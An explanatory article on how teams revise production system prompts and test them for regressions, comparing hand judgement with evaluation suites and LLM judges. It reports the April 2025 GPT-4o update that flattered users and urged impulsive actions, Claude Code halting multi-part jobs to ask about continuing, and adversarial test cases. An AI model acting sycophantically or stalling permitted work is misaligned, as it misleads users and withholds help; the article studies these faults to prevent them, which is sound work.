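# How production system prompts are revised and tested for regressions

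## What a system prompt is and how teams revise it

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives it before the user's first message in every conversation, and most users never see it. The prompt sets the assistant's name and manner, the tools it may use, the format of its answers, what it should refuse, and any legal or product rules the company wants it to follow. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the text of 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 companies in *Configuration, Not Conscience* and found the contents fairly mundane. By their rough automatic count, 58% of the words explain tools and procedures and about 5% set safety policy.

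Developers often revise system prompts. A new sentence can add a feature, correct an unwanted behaviour or adapt the prompt to a new model, and it takes effect as soon as the revised prompt goes live. Because the model processes the whole prompt together, a sentence meant to change one behaviour can change others.

### Who writes it, and what goes into it

The company that trained a model writes the system prompts for its own apps. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes the system prompts for its chat apps, including old versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes turning them into an archive that shows each change line by line.

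A business that builds on another company's model, such as an airline with a customer-service bot, writes its own system prompt and sends it with each request through the model's API, the interface that lets one program call another. The model's provider may also add a prompt that the business cannot read or edit. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right one, which suggested that OpenAI had added a hidden prompt. When he used the system prompt "speak french", GPT-5 gave the same date in French, so his prompt seemed to add to the hidden one rather than replace it.

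Software assembles the finished system prompt for each conversation from templates, which are fixed passages with slots for values that change. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, new in early September 2026, has a slot for the current date and time a few lines from the end. Putting the slot there saves money because a provider can store and reuse its processing of the unchanging text before it.

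Other blocks depend on the session. Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer mentions a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet the model produced detailed rules for that tool when Willison asked. According to the model, the rules came from blocks that the app adds for whichever features are switched on, such as memory, web search or file creation. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, but leaked prompts support it. Patsakis and colleagues matched five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked counterparts. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra text was about tools.

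In coding agents, programs that let a model edit files and run commands, the system prompt can be a small part of what the model receives. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five such agents, gave each the same one-line message and intercepted the first request to the main model. The latest request from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, was 74,078 characters long, with definitions of its 20 tools making up 77% and the system prompt 13%. One tool's description was longer than all the agent's other instruction text and included a rule about when the model may use the tool, so anyone who rewords a tool description is in practice editing the prompt.

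OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, run to more than 3,500 words and twice include a line against needless talk of goblins, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* pointed out. A leaked prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent has 34,900 words. But Anthropic cut Claude Code's prompt by 80% because its newest models do better with less instruction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*.

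### One edit, from complaint to release

Anthropic added two sentences to Fable 5.1's prompt telling Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because they come across as disingenuous. It is a fairly typical revision. It began with a common complaint about Claude's style, and someone at Anthropic then had to decide where to fix it. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) considers the edit a hot fix and guesses that the habit either resisted training or came up too late to train away.

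Someone then has to check the revision. Outsiders cannot see how Anthropic checked this one, but the usual methods are well known. The one that takes the least effort is a vibe check, in which someone tries the system by hand, without a fixed test or score, and judges whether the answers seem right. Willison did this with another part of the same prompt, a sample exchange in which Claude declines to draw Sonic the Hedgehog on a birthday banner and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When he typed in the same request, Claude offered the axolotl in nearly the same words as the sample.

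An evaluation suite is a fixed set of test inputs with a method of scoring the outputs, which the team runs again after each change. Its core is a golden set of curated inputs with known good answers or required properties. For the line about "honestly", a short script could count the forbidden words but could not assess whether the answers still sound frank. Teams often use an LLM judge for that, a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria. To learn what one line contributes, a tester can run an ablation by removing it from the prompt and rerunning the tests. In an A/B test, the team gives the two versions to two randomly chosen groups of real users and compares the results.

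Whatever the method, the team wants to know whether the complaint has gone away and whether the edit has caused a regression, a behaviour that works worse than it did before. For example, it would be a regression if Claude started striking out every "honestly" when a user asked it to proofread a letter.

Sometimes a team starts revising a prompt again as soon as the new text ships. In July 2025, xAI found that when users asked its chatbot Grok for its surname, Grok searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction to avoid such searches and, Willison noted, later appended "even when asked".

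### The other levers

Retraining, which changes the model itself, is the slowest remedy because a correction has to wait for a training run. The creature line in Codex exists because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause of the habit, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A trained model also lacks information about later events. Willison (2026) quotes the Claude Opus 5 prompt, which states that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July.

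Filters are separate checks on what goes into a model or comes out of it. Developers can change them within days, but filters can only block or redirect requests, not improve answers. When Fable 5 launched, critics objected that Anthropic was degrading the model's help with machine-learning research without telling users. *Behold Mythos!* reported that the company quickly changed the safeguard, so that such requests are now openly refused or sent to a weaker model with a notice.

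Rollback, a return to an earlier version of the prompt or model, can be as quick as a release, but it also discards whatever the newer version did better. Version 2.1.69 of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with one tool for looking up the others, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. Version 2.1.70 restored the definitions a day later. Claude Code's source is closed, so Paixão and colleagues could not trace the reason.

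Developers can sometimes edit a system prompt instead of retraining, even when the fault lies in the model. Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 showed some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely addressed them by updating the Claude.ai system prompt. Such a fix covers only the product that uses the edited prompt, so a company that calls the same model through the API with its own prompt does not get it.

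### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

An ordinary software test runs code on a fixed input and compares the output with the one correct answer. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that this method fails for language models because a model can give different outputs to the same input, several differently worded answers may be right, and the response depends on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. The usual methods still work for the conventional code around the model, such as the functions that fill in a template. For the model's behaviour, the researchers propose testing consistency. For example, a tester might phrase one programming request in 100 equivalent ways and require working code at least 95% of the time, whatever its style.

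Testers therefore have to measure a pass rate, which takes many runs. Suppose a behaviour holds 95% of the time before an edit and 90% after. In 20 runs of each version, a tester would expect one failure before the edit and two after, a difference too small to base a decision on. Catching that drop four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 430 runs of each version by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

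A harder problem is that nobody has written down everything the answers should do. Users have needs that the prompt does not state, and the model may or may not meet these unspecified requirements by default. Fable 5's prompt discouraged bullet points, and Breunig partly blames that rule for the model's habit of cramming curt, list-like points into dense paragraphs. A test that counted bullets would have passed those answers. The rule did not ask for readable paragraphs, so a test written from it would not have checked for them. Fable 5.1's prompt relaxes the rule and gives a reason for the part it keeps.

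### What change histories show

Programmers store code, including the prompts inside it, in repositories that record each saved change, called a commit, with a short message from its author. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, used these records to study 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Additions made up 30.1% of the edits, changes of meaning 25.5%, rewordings 17.4% and removals 8.8%. About 60% of the commits that changed a prompt added a feature to the software, and 19% fixed a bug.

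Developers rarely described their prompt changes in commit messages. Of 931 messages, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change, but 142 of those were as general as "Update prompts", so only about one in fifteen gave any specifics. Some edits also contradicted text that the developer had left in place. One developer changed an instruction to write code in chunks of 400 lines to chunks of 150, but left a request for the next 400 lines at the end of the prompt.

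Tafreshipour and colleagues then tried to rerun prompts from before and after documented changes. Only 7 of 101 projects had test cases or example inputs that made this possible. The output changed as intended in four, stayed the same in two, and changed in a way the developer had not asked for in one. Seven cases are too few to support a failure rate, so the more informative finding is that the other 94 projects lacked usable tests.

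Later studies found that prompts also lose instructions, and that some kinds grow only slightly. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents in 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life, but 67% of all disappearances came in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file. Only 0.9% of instructions included the reason for them. Skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular task, grow much less. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) covers 2,608 revisions of skill files, 55% of which added or deleted at least one rule or step. 60% of the revised files ended up longer, but the median gain was 18 words.

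Companies that sell coding agents delete nearly as much instruction text as they add. Across the five agents that Paixão and colleagues followed, new releases added 306,176 characters and removed 263,685. Most releases changed nothing of substance, and half of each agent's editing happened in just 5 to 10 releases. Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models follow a similar pattern. Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed per release, for a net gain of 362.

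These vendors also seem to explain their changes more often. In the four agents with open code, 48% of the changes came with a direct reason for the new wording, and another 42% came with a reason only for the accompanying software change. This doesn't prove that habits have improved since 2024, because Paixão and colleagues read review discussions and linked bug reports, while the earlier study covered only commit messages. Review does seem to matter, since only 7% of the changes that went through a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can discuss before it takes effect, had no stated reason, compared with 38% of those that didn't.

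Developers disagree about how to make and check prompt edits. Some trust vibe checks by people who know the product well, and suspect that a score will miss what users care about. Others would release no change until it has passed an evaluation suite. When a failure appears in use, many teams write a prompt patch, a small edit made quickly to stop it, while critics of that habit would fix the model in training. Still others would have a program try many wordings and keep whichever scores best. Much of the disagreement is about unsettled questions: why an edit aimed at one behaviour alters others, whether tests before release catch the regressions users later notice, how much harm each added special-case rule does, and how much teams are protected by version control and by staged release, in which a small share of users gets the change first.

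## The case for judging changes by hand

Judging a change by hand takes minutes, while an evaluation suite takes much longer to build and someone has to keep it up to date. That is a lot to ask of a small team whose product changes every week. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building such suites, acknowledges that teams get a long way at first with manual testing, intuition and daily use of their own product. Early changes tend to have large effects, which show up in a handful of tries.

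People who favour judging by hand cite its speed, but they also think that a good reader notices things nobody thought to score, and that a team often can't say what it wants until it has seen some outputs.

### Claude Code and its first users

Claude Code became the standard example of judging changes by hand. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview from May 2025, lead engineer Boris Cherny explained how the team chose the way the agent finds code. Early versions looked passages up in an index built in advance from the user's files. After trying that and several other search tools, the team settled on letting the model run as many ordinary text searches as it needed. Cherny said this beat everything else by a wide margin. When a host asked on what benchmark, he said it was mostly vibes, though there were some internal benchmarks too. The team also dropped the index because it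 went out of date as the code changed and was a security risk.

Cherny and his colleagues had good reason to trust their impressions, because they used the product all day. They gave it first to the core team and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, and saw the number of daily users climb before they offered it to anyone outside. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu, who manages the product, said new features still go to Anthropic's staff first and ship only if enough staff keep using them.

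Wu also described Claude Code behaviors that users dislike, such as telling people it was time to go to sleep, or finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue. An engineer probably wouldn't have thought to test for the bedtime advice before anyone complained about it. The team now ranks such complaints by priority and builds a test for each, so in these cases a person noticed the problem before any test existed.

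### Learning what you want by reading

The standard way to build a test is to write down the criteria and then score outputs against them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners try this and found that they kept changing the criteria as they read the outputs. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to pick up to three well-known people or things out of a tweet and write a sentence about each. Participants had 100 outputs and up to 40 minutes. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote automatic checks for them. Participants marked outputs good or bad so that the tool could keep the checks that agreed with their marks.

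Participants' criteria changed as they read more outputs, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them, for example, had required every item in an answer to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any answer with a single exception. After reading more, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Another participant couldn't decide whether the model should be allowed to list "Nike" when the tweet had only the hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

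The study was small, and its volunteers had answered a Twitter post about this problem. Most worked on a task that wasn't their own, and few had time to repeat the process. Their criteria might have stopped changing with another hour or two, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adjusting their standards to this model's outputs, and a new model or an edited prompt would produce different ones. If they're right, criteria that a team sets before an edit may miss whatever is new in the outputs after it.

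But criteria drift is also a problem for vibe checks. The change from "all" to "most" may have been a sensible correction, or the reader may have got used to a fault. People who judge prompt edits by eye usually keep no record of the standard they applied last month, and if that standard drifts towards whatever the model does, they can't use it to tell that the model has got worse. Readers also disagree. Two participants had the same criterion about hashtags, but one wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether and the other wanted it to keep the name and drop the hash symbol.

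### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of human judgement doing better than test scores is an update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. The fault came from a training update, not a prompt edit, so the case isn't evidence of what prompt edits do. But after any change, a team may have to decide, as OpenAI did, what to do when the scores look good and a few experienced people are uneasy.

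OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked model updates at the time. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, meaning fixed tests with no live users, on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. It also ran separate safety tests and gave promising candidates to a small number of users in an A/B test. Staff who knew OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour spent a good deal of time talking to each new model. The company calls this step a "vibe check" and intends it to catch problems that the automated tests and A/B tests miss.

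The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and launched the model.

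The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI concluded that launching had been a mistake and that it should have paid more attention to its testers. It said that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give spot checks more weight. It also said it would release some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In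 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The testers were right, but "slightly off" didn't identify what to fix or how bad the problem was. OpenAI's account also doesn't include how many earlier updates felt slightly off to someone and turned out fine. If testers say this about most updates, the warning was much weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight.

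The episode also shows that expert reading and direct user feedback, which defenders of hand judgement often recommend together, can give different results. Users in the A/B test liked the sycophantic model, and users' ratings had probably helped make it sycophantic. Before launch, the unease of a few people who knew what the model was supposed to be like was a better guide. After launch, user feedback helped reveal the problem within days.

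### The argument of 2025

Practitioners were meanwhile arguing in public about whether product teams need evaluation suites. The consultant Hamel Husain made an early case for them in *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (2024), writing that the unsuccessful products he had seen almost always lacked a robust way to evaluate outputs. Willison (2025) agreed, and called a robust approach to evaluation the most important difference between well-engineered AI systems and ones whose developers just hope they work.

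A backlash against evals followed. Chaves's *Are evals dead?* collects some of the blunter remarks, including the head of AgentOps calling evals "a scam" and the head of Helicone swearing at them. The critics' main example was Claude Code, a great success that supposedly had no evaluation suite.

Some of the most vocal people in this debate had a commercial interest in it. Ankur Goyal, who runs the evaluation software company Braintrust, wrote that A/B testing was no longer enough for AI products and that evals were the future. Raindrop, which sells software that monitors AI products in use, replied with *Thoughts on Evals*. Its most persuasive point is that teams tend to write a test after they have found a failure, so a test suite becomes a collection of problems they already know about. Raindrop would keep around 100 cases to make sure a change breaks nothing obvious, ship to a small sample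 of users and look for signs of trouble. But it also reports that it needs evals to change its own product without breaking things, so its disagreement with Goyal was about how far to rely on them.

Hamel Husain teaches a course on evaluation with Shankar, who was first author on the criteria drift study. In Lenny's Newsletter's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, they called the claim about Claude Code misleading and argued that using your own product isn't enough for most AI products. Yet their method starts with a person reading real conversations and noting what went wrong, before anyone writes a test. On that point they agree with the people who trust vibes. Goyal debated the engineer Malte Ubl in Latent Space's *The Great Evals Debate* in December 2025, and one of the main points was that vibes and formal tests are both feedback loops, which differ in effort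 and rigour.

The claim about Claude Code was roughly true of its beginnings. According to Anthropic, the team started with quick changes based on feedback from staff and outside users. It added evals later, first for narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering. By July 2026 the system prompt had an owner who had to approve any change. Thariq Shihipar, who works on the product with Wu, told Willison that the recent 80% cut to the prompt had taken "a bunch of evals". When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a tweak to the prompt improved the output, Wu said it could not, although it did a lot to avoid regressions.

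In 2026 the complaint is more often that teams have evaluation suites but ignore them. *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026), a blog post for product managers, reports that most serious AI products now have a suite, but that many suites have never caught anything or changed a decision. A LangChain survey suggests that plenty of teams still have none. According to *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone* (Pan, 2025), the survey found that 52% of organisations run offline evaluations and 37% evaluate live traffic.

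Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam, who have worked on dozens of AI products, take a middle position in O'Reilly's *Evals Are NOT All You Need*. They would start with 10 to 50 good examples, expect real users to do things the examples don't cover, and add what they learn to the tests. Few people in this debate now defend relying on informal impressions alone for a mature product.

### How many outputs someone has to read

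A calculation shows where reading by hand stops working. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) breaks the chance of finding a fault in any one output into the chances that the situation arises, that the model gets it wrong, and that the reader notices. Multiplying these three chances gives the overall chance, *q*.

The chance that one output reveals nothing is 1 − *q*. If the outputs are independent, the chance that *N* of them all reveal nothing is (1 − *q*) to the power *N*. A reader who wants to find the fault with probability *p* therefore needs that figure to fall to 1 − *p*, and taking logarithms gives:

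N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose a situation comes up in 20% of conversations, the model mishandles it half the time, and the reader always notices. Then *q* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.1. To have a 95% chance of finding the fault, the reader needs log(0.05) / log(0.9) ≈ 28.4 outputs, which rounds up to 29. One person can read that many in about an hour, though the work is tedious.

A rarer fault takes much more reading to find. Suppose a travel assistant should mention visa rules, but they matter in only 2% of conversations, the assistant omits them a quarter of the time, and the reader notices four omissions in five. Then *q* is 0.004 and the reader needs 748 outputs. Reading them at two minutes each takes about 25 hours, and the reader has to start again after the next edit to the prompt. Someone who reads 20 outputs has an 88% chance of finding the more common fault and about an 8% chance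 of finding this one.

The formula somewhat underestimates skilled testers, because it assumes they read a random sample. A tester who suspects a problem with visas can ask only about visas. The situation then arises every time, *q* rises to 0.2, and 14 outputs are enough. This is probably much of what experts do in a good vibe check. It works only for faults they suspect, though, and the side effects of a prompt edit often appear where nobody has thought to look.

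The chance of noticing a problem also varies. Criteria drift suggests that it can rise as people read and work out what bothers them. It can also be close to zero, and then more reading hardly helps. Sycophancy in GPT-4o may have been such a case, since a single flattering answer can seem merely friendly.

Finding a fault is also easier than finding a regression. A reader who spots a missing visa warning in the new version still has to check how often the old version left it out. Anthropic describes teams facing this problem when users report that an agent feels worse after a change and nobody can tell a real decline from noise.

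### Letting users do the reading

Defenders of hand judgement have a good reply to this arithmetic, which is that users read the output too. Reganti and Badam give the example of a support bot that handles 5,000 conversations a day. Its users get through 748 conversations in under four hours, and they bring up situations that no tester would have invented. There is some evidence that real use exposes a lot. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that the company's teams roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch to prevent regressions in secondary measures, such as crash rates or user retention, that no offline evaluation had flagged. These are product experiments in general, not just prompt changes, and Spotify found the regressions by measurement rather than by anyone's impression.

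Users also have to report the problems they notice. If only one in a thousand of those who notice the missing visa warning complains, the team needs about 749,000 conversations for a 95% chance of at least one complaint, which would take the support bot five months. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and if each had one conversation a week, it would reach that number in about 15 minutes. So this reply is much stronger for teams with the largest products than for the small teams that have the most reason to skip building a test suite.

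The harm a mistake can do also matters. Chaves points out that coding agents' mistakes do unusually little harm, because a developer is there to catch them and complain. The people who build coding agents also use them, which is rare for other products. Steve observes that doctors don't try out a clinical tool for its makers between patients. A patient who gets plausible bad advice may never learn that it was bad, and if nobody notices the fault, *q* stays near zero however many patients use the product.

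## The case for testing every change against an evaluation suite

When users can't tell that an answer is wrong, as when a patient gets plausible but bad advice, the developers have to find the fault themselves. An evaluation suite lets them check for the same faults after every edit. On the strict version of this view, no change to a system prompt ships until it has passed the suite, even if the change is one sentence, because the person who writes an edit can't reliably tell whether it is harmless. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) reports that one model's passing answers fell from 26 out of 30 to 9 after some generic rules were added to its prompt.

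A suite also preserves what a team has learned from past failures better than a prompt does. Hardly any of the instructions that Chakrabarti tracked came with a reason, so a developer may delete a puzzling rule without knowing what it was meant to prevent. If the suite includes a test for the old failure, that test fails and the developer can restore the rule before users notice. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) also adds attacks to the suite when a tester tricks the model into breaking a rule, and reruns them after each change.

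Two runs of a suite are comparable because the inputs and criteria stay the same. OpenAI's *Evaluations Example* tests a program that summarizes phone notifications. The example runs ten batches of notifications through the old prompt, then through an edited one that asks for summaries longer than necessary. An LLM judge marks each summary correct if it is concise and snappy, and the edited prompt scores much lower. The fault is deliberate and obvious, so the example doesn't show how well the method finds subtle regressions. OpenAI also explains how to run the comparison on stored requests from real use.

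Test results help when colleagues disagree about an edit. Someone who prefers the new wording can show a doubtful colleague 20 conversations that the old prompt handled badly and the new one handles well, which is more persuasive than saying it feels better. In regulated industries, a company may also have to justify the change to an auditor. Zhou would keep the results as evidence and decide in advance which ones block a release, because people may otherwise ignore even good tests.

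Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two Google engineers, argue in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* that the main purpose of an evaluation suite is to give developers confidence that an edit hasn't made the agent worse, rather than to show that the agent has become 2% better.

### Building a suite from real conversations

A hypothetical online shop sells kitchenware. Its support assistant can search the shop's policies, look up orders and parcels, and pass a customer to staff. The shop gives refunds on items returned within 30 days of delivery and on anything that arrives broken. The system prompt tells the assistant to follow that policy, but customers keep complaining that it promised them refunds the shop won't pay.

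The team starts by reading transcripts. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend that someone who knows the subject write a free-form note on each conversation. The note usually covers only the first mistake, because later ones often follow from it. The same person then sorts the notes into kinds of failure and counts each kind.

*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026) suggests starting with about 100 varied conversations. A reviewer should read at least the first 30 without AI help, because a model's early guesses can bias the reviewer. After that, a coding agent can search the rest for similar failures while the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The reviewer stops when further conversations reveal no new kinds of failure. Suppose the kitchenware shop's reviewer finds nine improper refund promises in 100 conversations,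 and six angry customers who should have reached a person sooner.

The team then turns each kind of failure into a property that someone can check. "Doesn't tell a customer to expect a refund that the policy rules out" is better than the vague "handles refunds well", because two people who know the policy would nearly always agree on whether a reply passes. Such agreement is Anthropic's standard for a good test. Husain and Shankar's FAQ, *AI Evals*, recommends pass-or-fail verdicts over marks from 1 to 5, because reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and often choose the middle mark to avoid a hard decision.

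Next the team collects cases, most of which should be ordinary requests from real conversations. Rare situations may not turn up in 100 conversations, so the team can create some by combining features, such as a gift, a delivery 31 days ago and a lost receipt. *AI Evals* advises choosing the combinations first and having a model write them up as messages, because a model without this structure produces generic, repetitive questions. The team also needs adversarial cases, in which someone tries to get round the rules, for example by claiming that a manager has already approved the refund.

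The suite must include some customers who are entitled to refunds, because otherwise a prompt that refuses everyone gets full marks. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested web search in Claude's app, so it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the tests.

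Simple scripts can score many of the properties. If the assistant says it has passed a customer to staff, a script can look for the transfer in the shop's records. Anthropic recommends checking results this way instead of requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's author didn't expect. A script can also check that a reply about a parcel contains the date from the tracking system. But a script can't recognise every way of promising a refund, so the shop needs an LLM judge for that.

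The tests themselves can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, partly because the scoring rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991. After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. A team can catch some of these errors by writing a correct answer for each case and confirming that it passes. It should also read the transcripts of failed cases to see whether the model made a mistake or the test rejected a good answer.

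### Checking the judge against people

An LLM judge can be wrong too, so the team has to test it before relying on its verdicts. For each kind of failure that needs a judge, Husain and Shankar recommend having a trusted expert label 100 to 200 replies as passes or failures. The shop's transcripts contain too few improper promises for this, so the team runs the current prompt on many more refund requests and has its head of customer service label 150 of the replies.

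The team sets 24 of these aside as possible examples for the judge's prompt. It uses another 63 to improve that prompt by reading the cases where the judge and the expert disagree. It saves the remaining 63 for a final check. Nobody should look at the judge's results on those until the prompt is finished, because a judge repeatedly adjusted to fit one set of replies may do worse on new ones.

Overall agreement is a misleading measure of a judge. If nine replies in 100 contain an improper promise, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 91% of the time but catches none of them. *AI Evals* therefore uses the true positive rate, which is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the true negative rate, which is the share of good replies that it passes. Suppose the shop's final set contains 30 replies with improper promises and 33 good ones. If the judge catches 27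 of the bad replies and passes 31 of the good ones, its rates are 90% and 94%.

A judge like that would be adequate for comparing two prompts on refund cases, where improper promises are common, but less useful for monitoring live traffic. If 90 of 1,000 live replies contained improper promises, it would flag 81 of them along with about 55 good replies, so about two in five flags would be wrong.

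Some simple precautions make judges more accurate. Husain and Shankar give each judge only one kind of failure to look for, and only the parts of the conversation it needs. Anthropic lets the judge answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information. Commey recommends giving the judge a reference answer. To compare two replies, Commey would run the judge twice, swapping their order the second time, and call it a tie or ask a person if the verdict changes. The team has to repeat the check against human labels whenever the judge's model changes.

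### Tests for new abilities and tests for old ones

Anthropic distinguishes capability evals, which measure things a system can't yet do reliably, from regression evals, which check that it can still do what it did before. A capability eval should start with a low pass rate, so the team has something to improve. The system should pass a regression eval nearly every time, and a drop in the score means something has broken. Once the system passes a capability eval consistently, the team can move those cases into the regression suite. At the kitchenware shop, the improper refund cases start in the capability eval because the assistant fails many of them, while the delivery cases belong in the regression suite because it already handles them well.

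*AI Evals* warns that a team passing all its tests probably isn't challenging its system enough, and that a 70% pass rate might be more meaningful. That makes sense for capability evals, but a regression suite with a 70% pass rate would be hard to use, because a new failure could easily go unnoticed among the old ones.

Practitioners disagree about when to write the tests. Anthropic recommends building them before the system can pass them, partly because this makes a team decide what success means. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this because they think nobody can predict all the ways a language model will fail. They would write tests for failures they have seen, with exceptions for fixed requirements such as never mentioning competitors. Mullen and Gunderman would start even later, once an agent works well enough for its developers to use it on its own code.

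The disagreement hardly matters for edits that correct a fault, because someone has already seen the failure. It matters more for edits that add a feature, since there are no conversations to read yet. A few tests written in advance seem worthwhile for those edits, as long as the team expects to replace some of them after reading real outputs, as criteria drift will likely require.

### Commey's loop and the minimum suite

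Commey organises the work as a loop with four steps: define, test, diagnose and fix. A team first puts its requirements into testable terms. "Helpful", for example, might become a reply within five seconds that gives the customer a next step and avoids jargon. The team then runs the system on its golden set and sorts the failures to find patterns, which Commey considers more important than the overall score. Finally, it changes the prompt, the document search or the model, and runs the tests again.

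The paper also proposes a Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite, a list of what a team should have before anyone relies on its test results. Every application needs a golden set that deliberately includes unusual and adversarial cases, and Commey suggests at least 100 examples for an early product. It also needs explicit pass conditions, a record of which prompt and model versions produced each result, and a sample of outputs that people have reviewed, so the team can check that its automatic scores match human judgement.

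Systems that answer from retrieved documents need additional tests, because the search can miss the right document or the model can misread it. Commey suggests testing search and answers separately. To test the search, people mark which documents contain the answer to each question, and the team measures how many of those documents the search finds. As a starting point, Commey suggests that about 80% of them should appear in the first five results. The team then checks that the answer cites its sources and that the sources support it. The test set should also include questions that the documents don't answer, to check whether the model responds that the answer is missing.

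A system that uses tools can also do damage. Its suite should cover whole tasks, including some where the model has to recover from a tool failure and some it should refuse. The team measures how often tool calls succeed and runs the tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm. People review any action the system can't undo.

The shop's assistant reads policies and looks up parcels, so it needs all of this. Commey wants each test linked to a particular failure, and each score backed by evidence that it measures that failure, so that an outsider can check the team's decision. The numbers are starting points that each team has to adjust. Commey's experiments show that a small suite can reveal harm from a prompt edit, but they don't test whether teams with a minimum suite ship fewer regressions than teams without one.

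### The refund rule, before and after

The shop's suite has 120 cases in four slices, which are groups of related cases that the team scores together. The team runs each case three times and counts it as passed only if all three replies pass, since a customer gets just one reply. An assistant that handles a case correctly 75% of the time passes all three runs only about 42% of the time.

With the current prompt, the assistant passes 12 of the 30 cases where the policy rules out a refund. A developer adds a rule: "Never promise a customer anything about refunds or compensation. Say that a member of staff will review the request and confirm." The team then reruns the suite.

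| Slice | Cases | Passed with the old prompt | Passed with the first rule | Passed with the narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund not allowed | 30 | 12 | 29 | 28 |
| Refund allowed | 20 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Delivery | 40 | 38 | 27 | 37 |
| Everything else | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 120 | 96 | 101 | 111 |

The refund problem is almost gone and the total has gone up, but the assistant now fails 13 delivery cases instead of two. A team that looked only at the total would ship the rule. This team holds the edit back and reads the failures. In most of them, a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the assistant has the date from the tracking system but replies that staff will confirm it. The developer meant the rule to cover refunds and compensation, but the assistant seems to treat a delivery date as another promise it mustn't make.

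The developer replaces the rule with a narrower one: "Before you tell a customer that they will get a refund, check the order against the refund policy. If the policy doesn't allow one, say so and offer to pass the request to staff. Continue to give delivery dates from the tracking system." This version passes 28 of the improper refund cases and 37 of the delivery cases. The one delivery case it loses could easily be chance, but the first rule lost 11, which is too many to dismiss as chance.

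The team accepts the narrower rule and releases it to a small share of customers first. It records the results of all three runs alongside the change. If someone later proposes deleting the sentence about delivery dates, the team can look up why it is there and run the delivery cases without it.

### What a suite costs and how it ages

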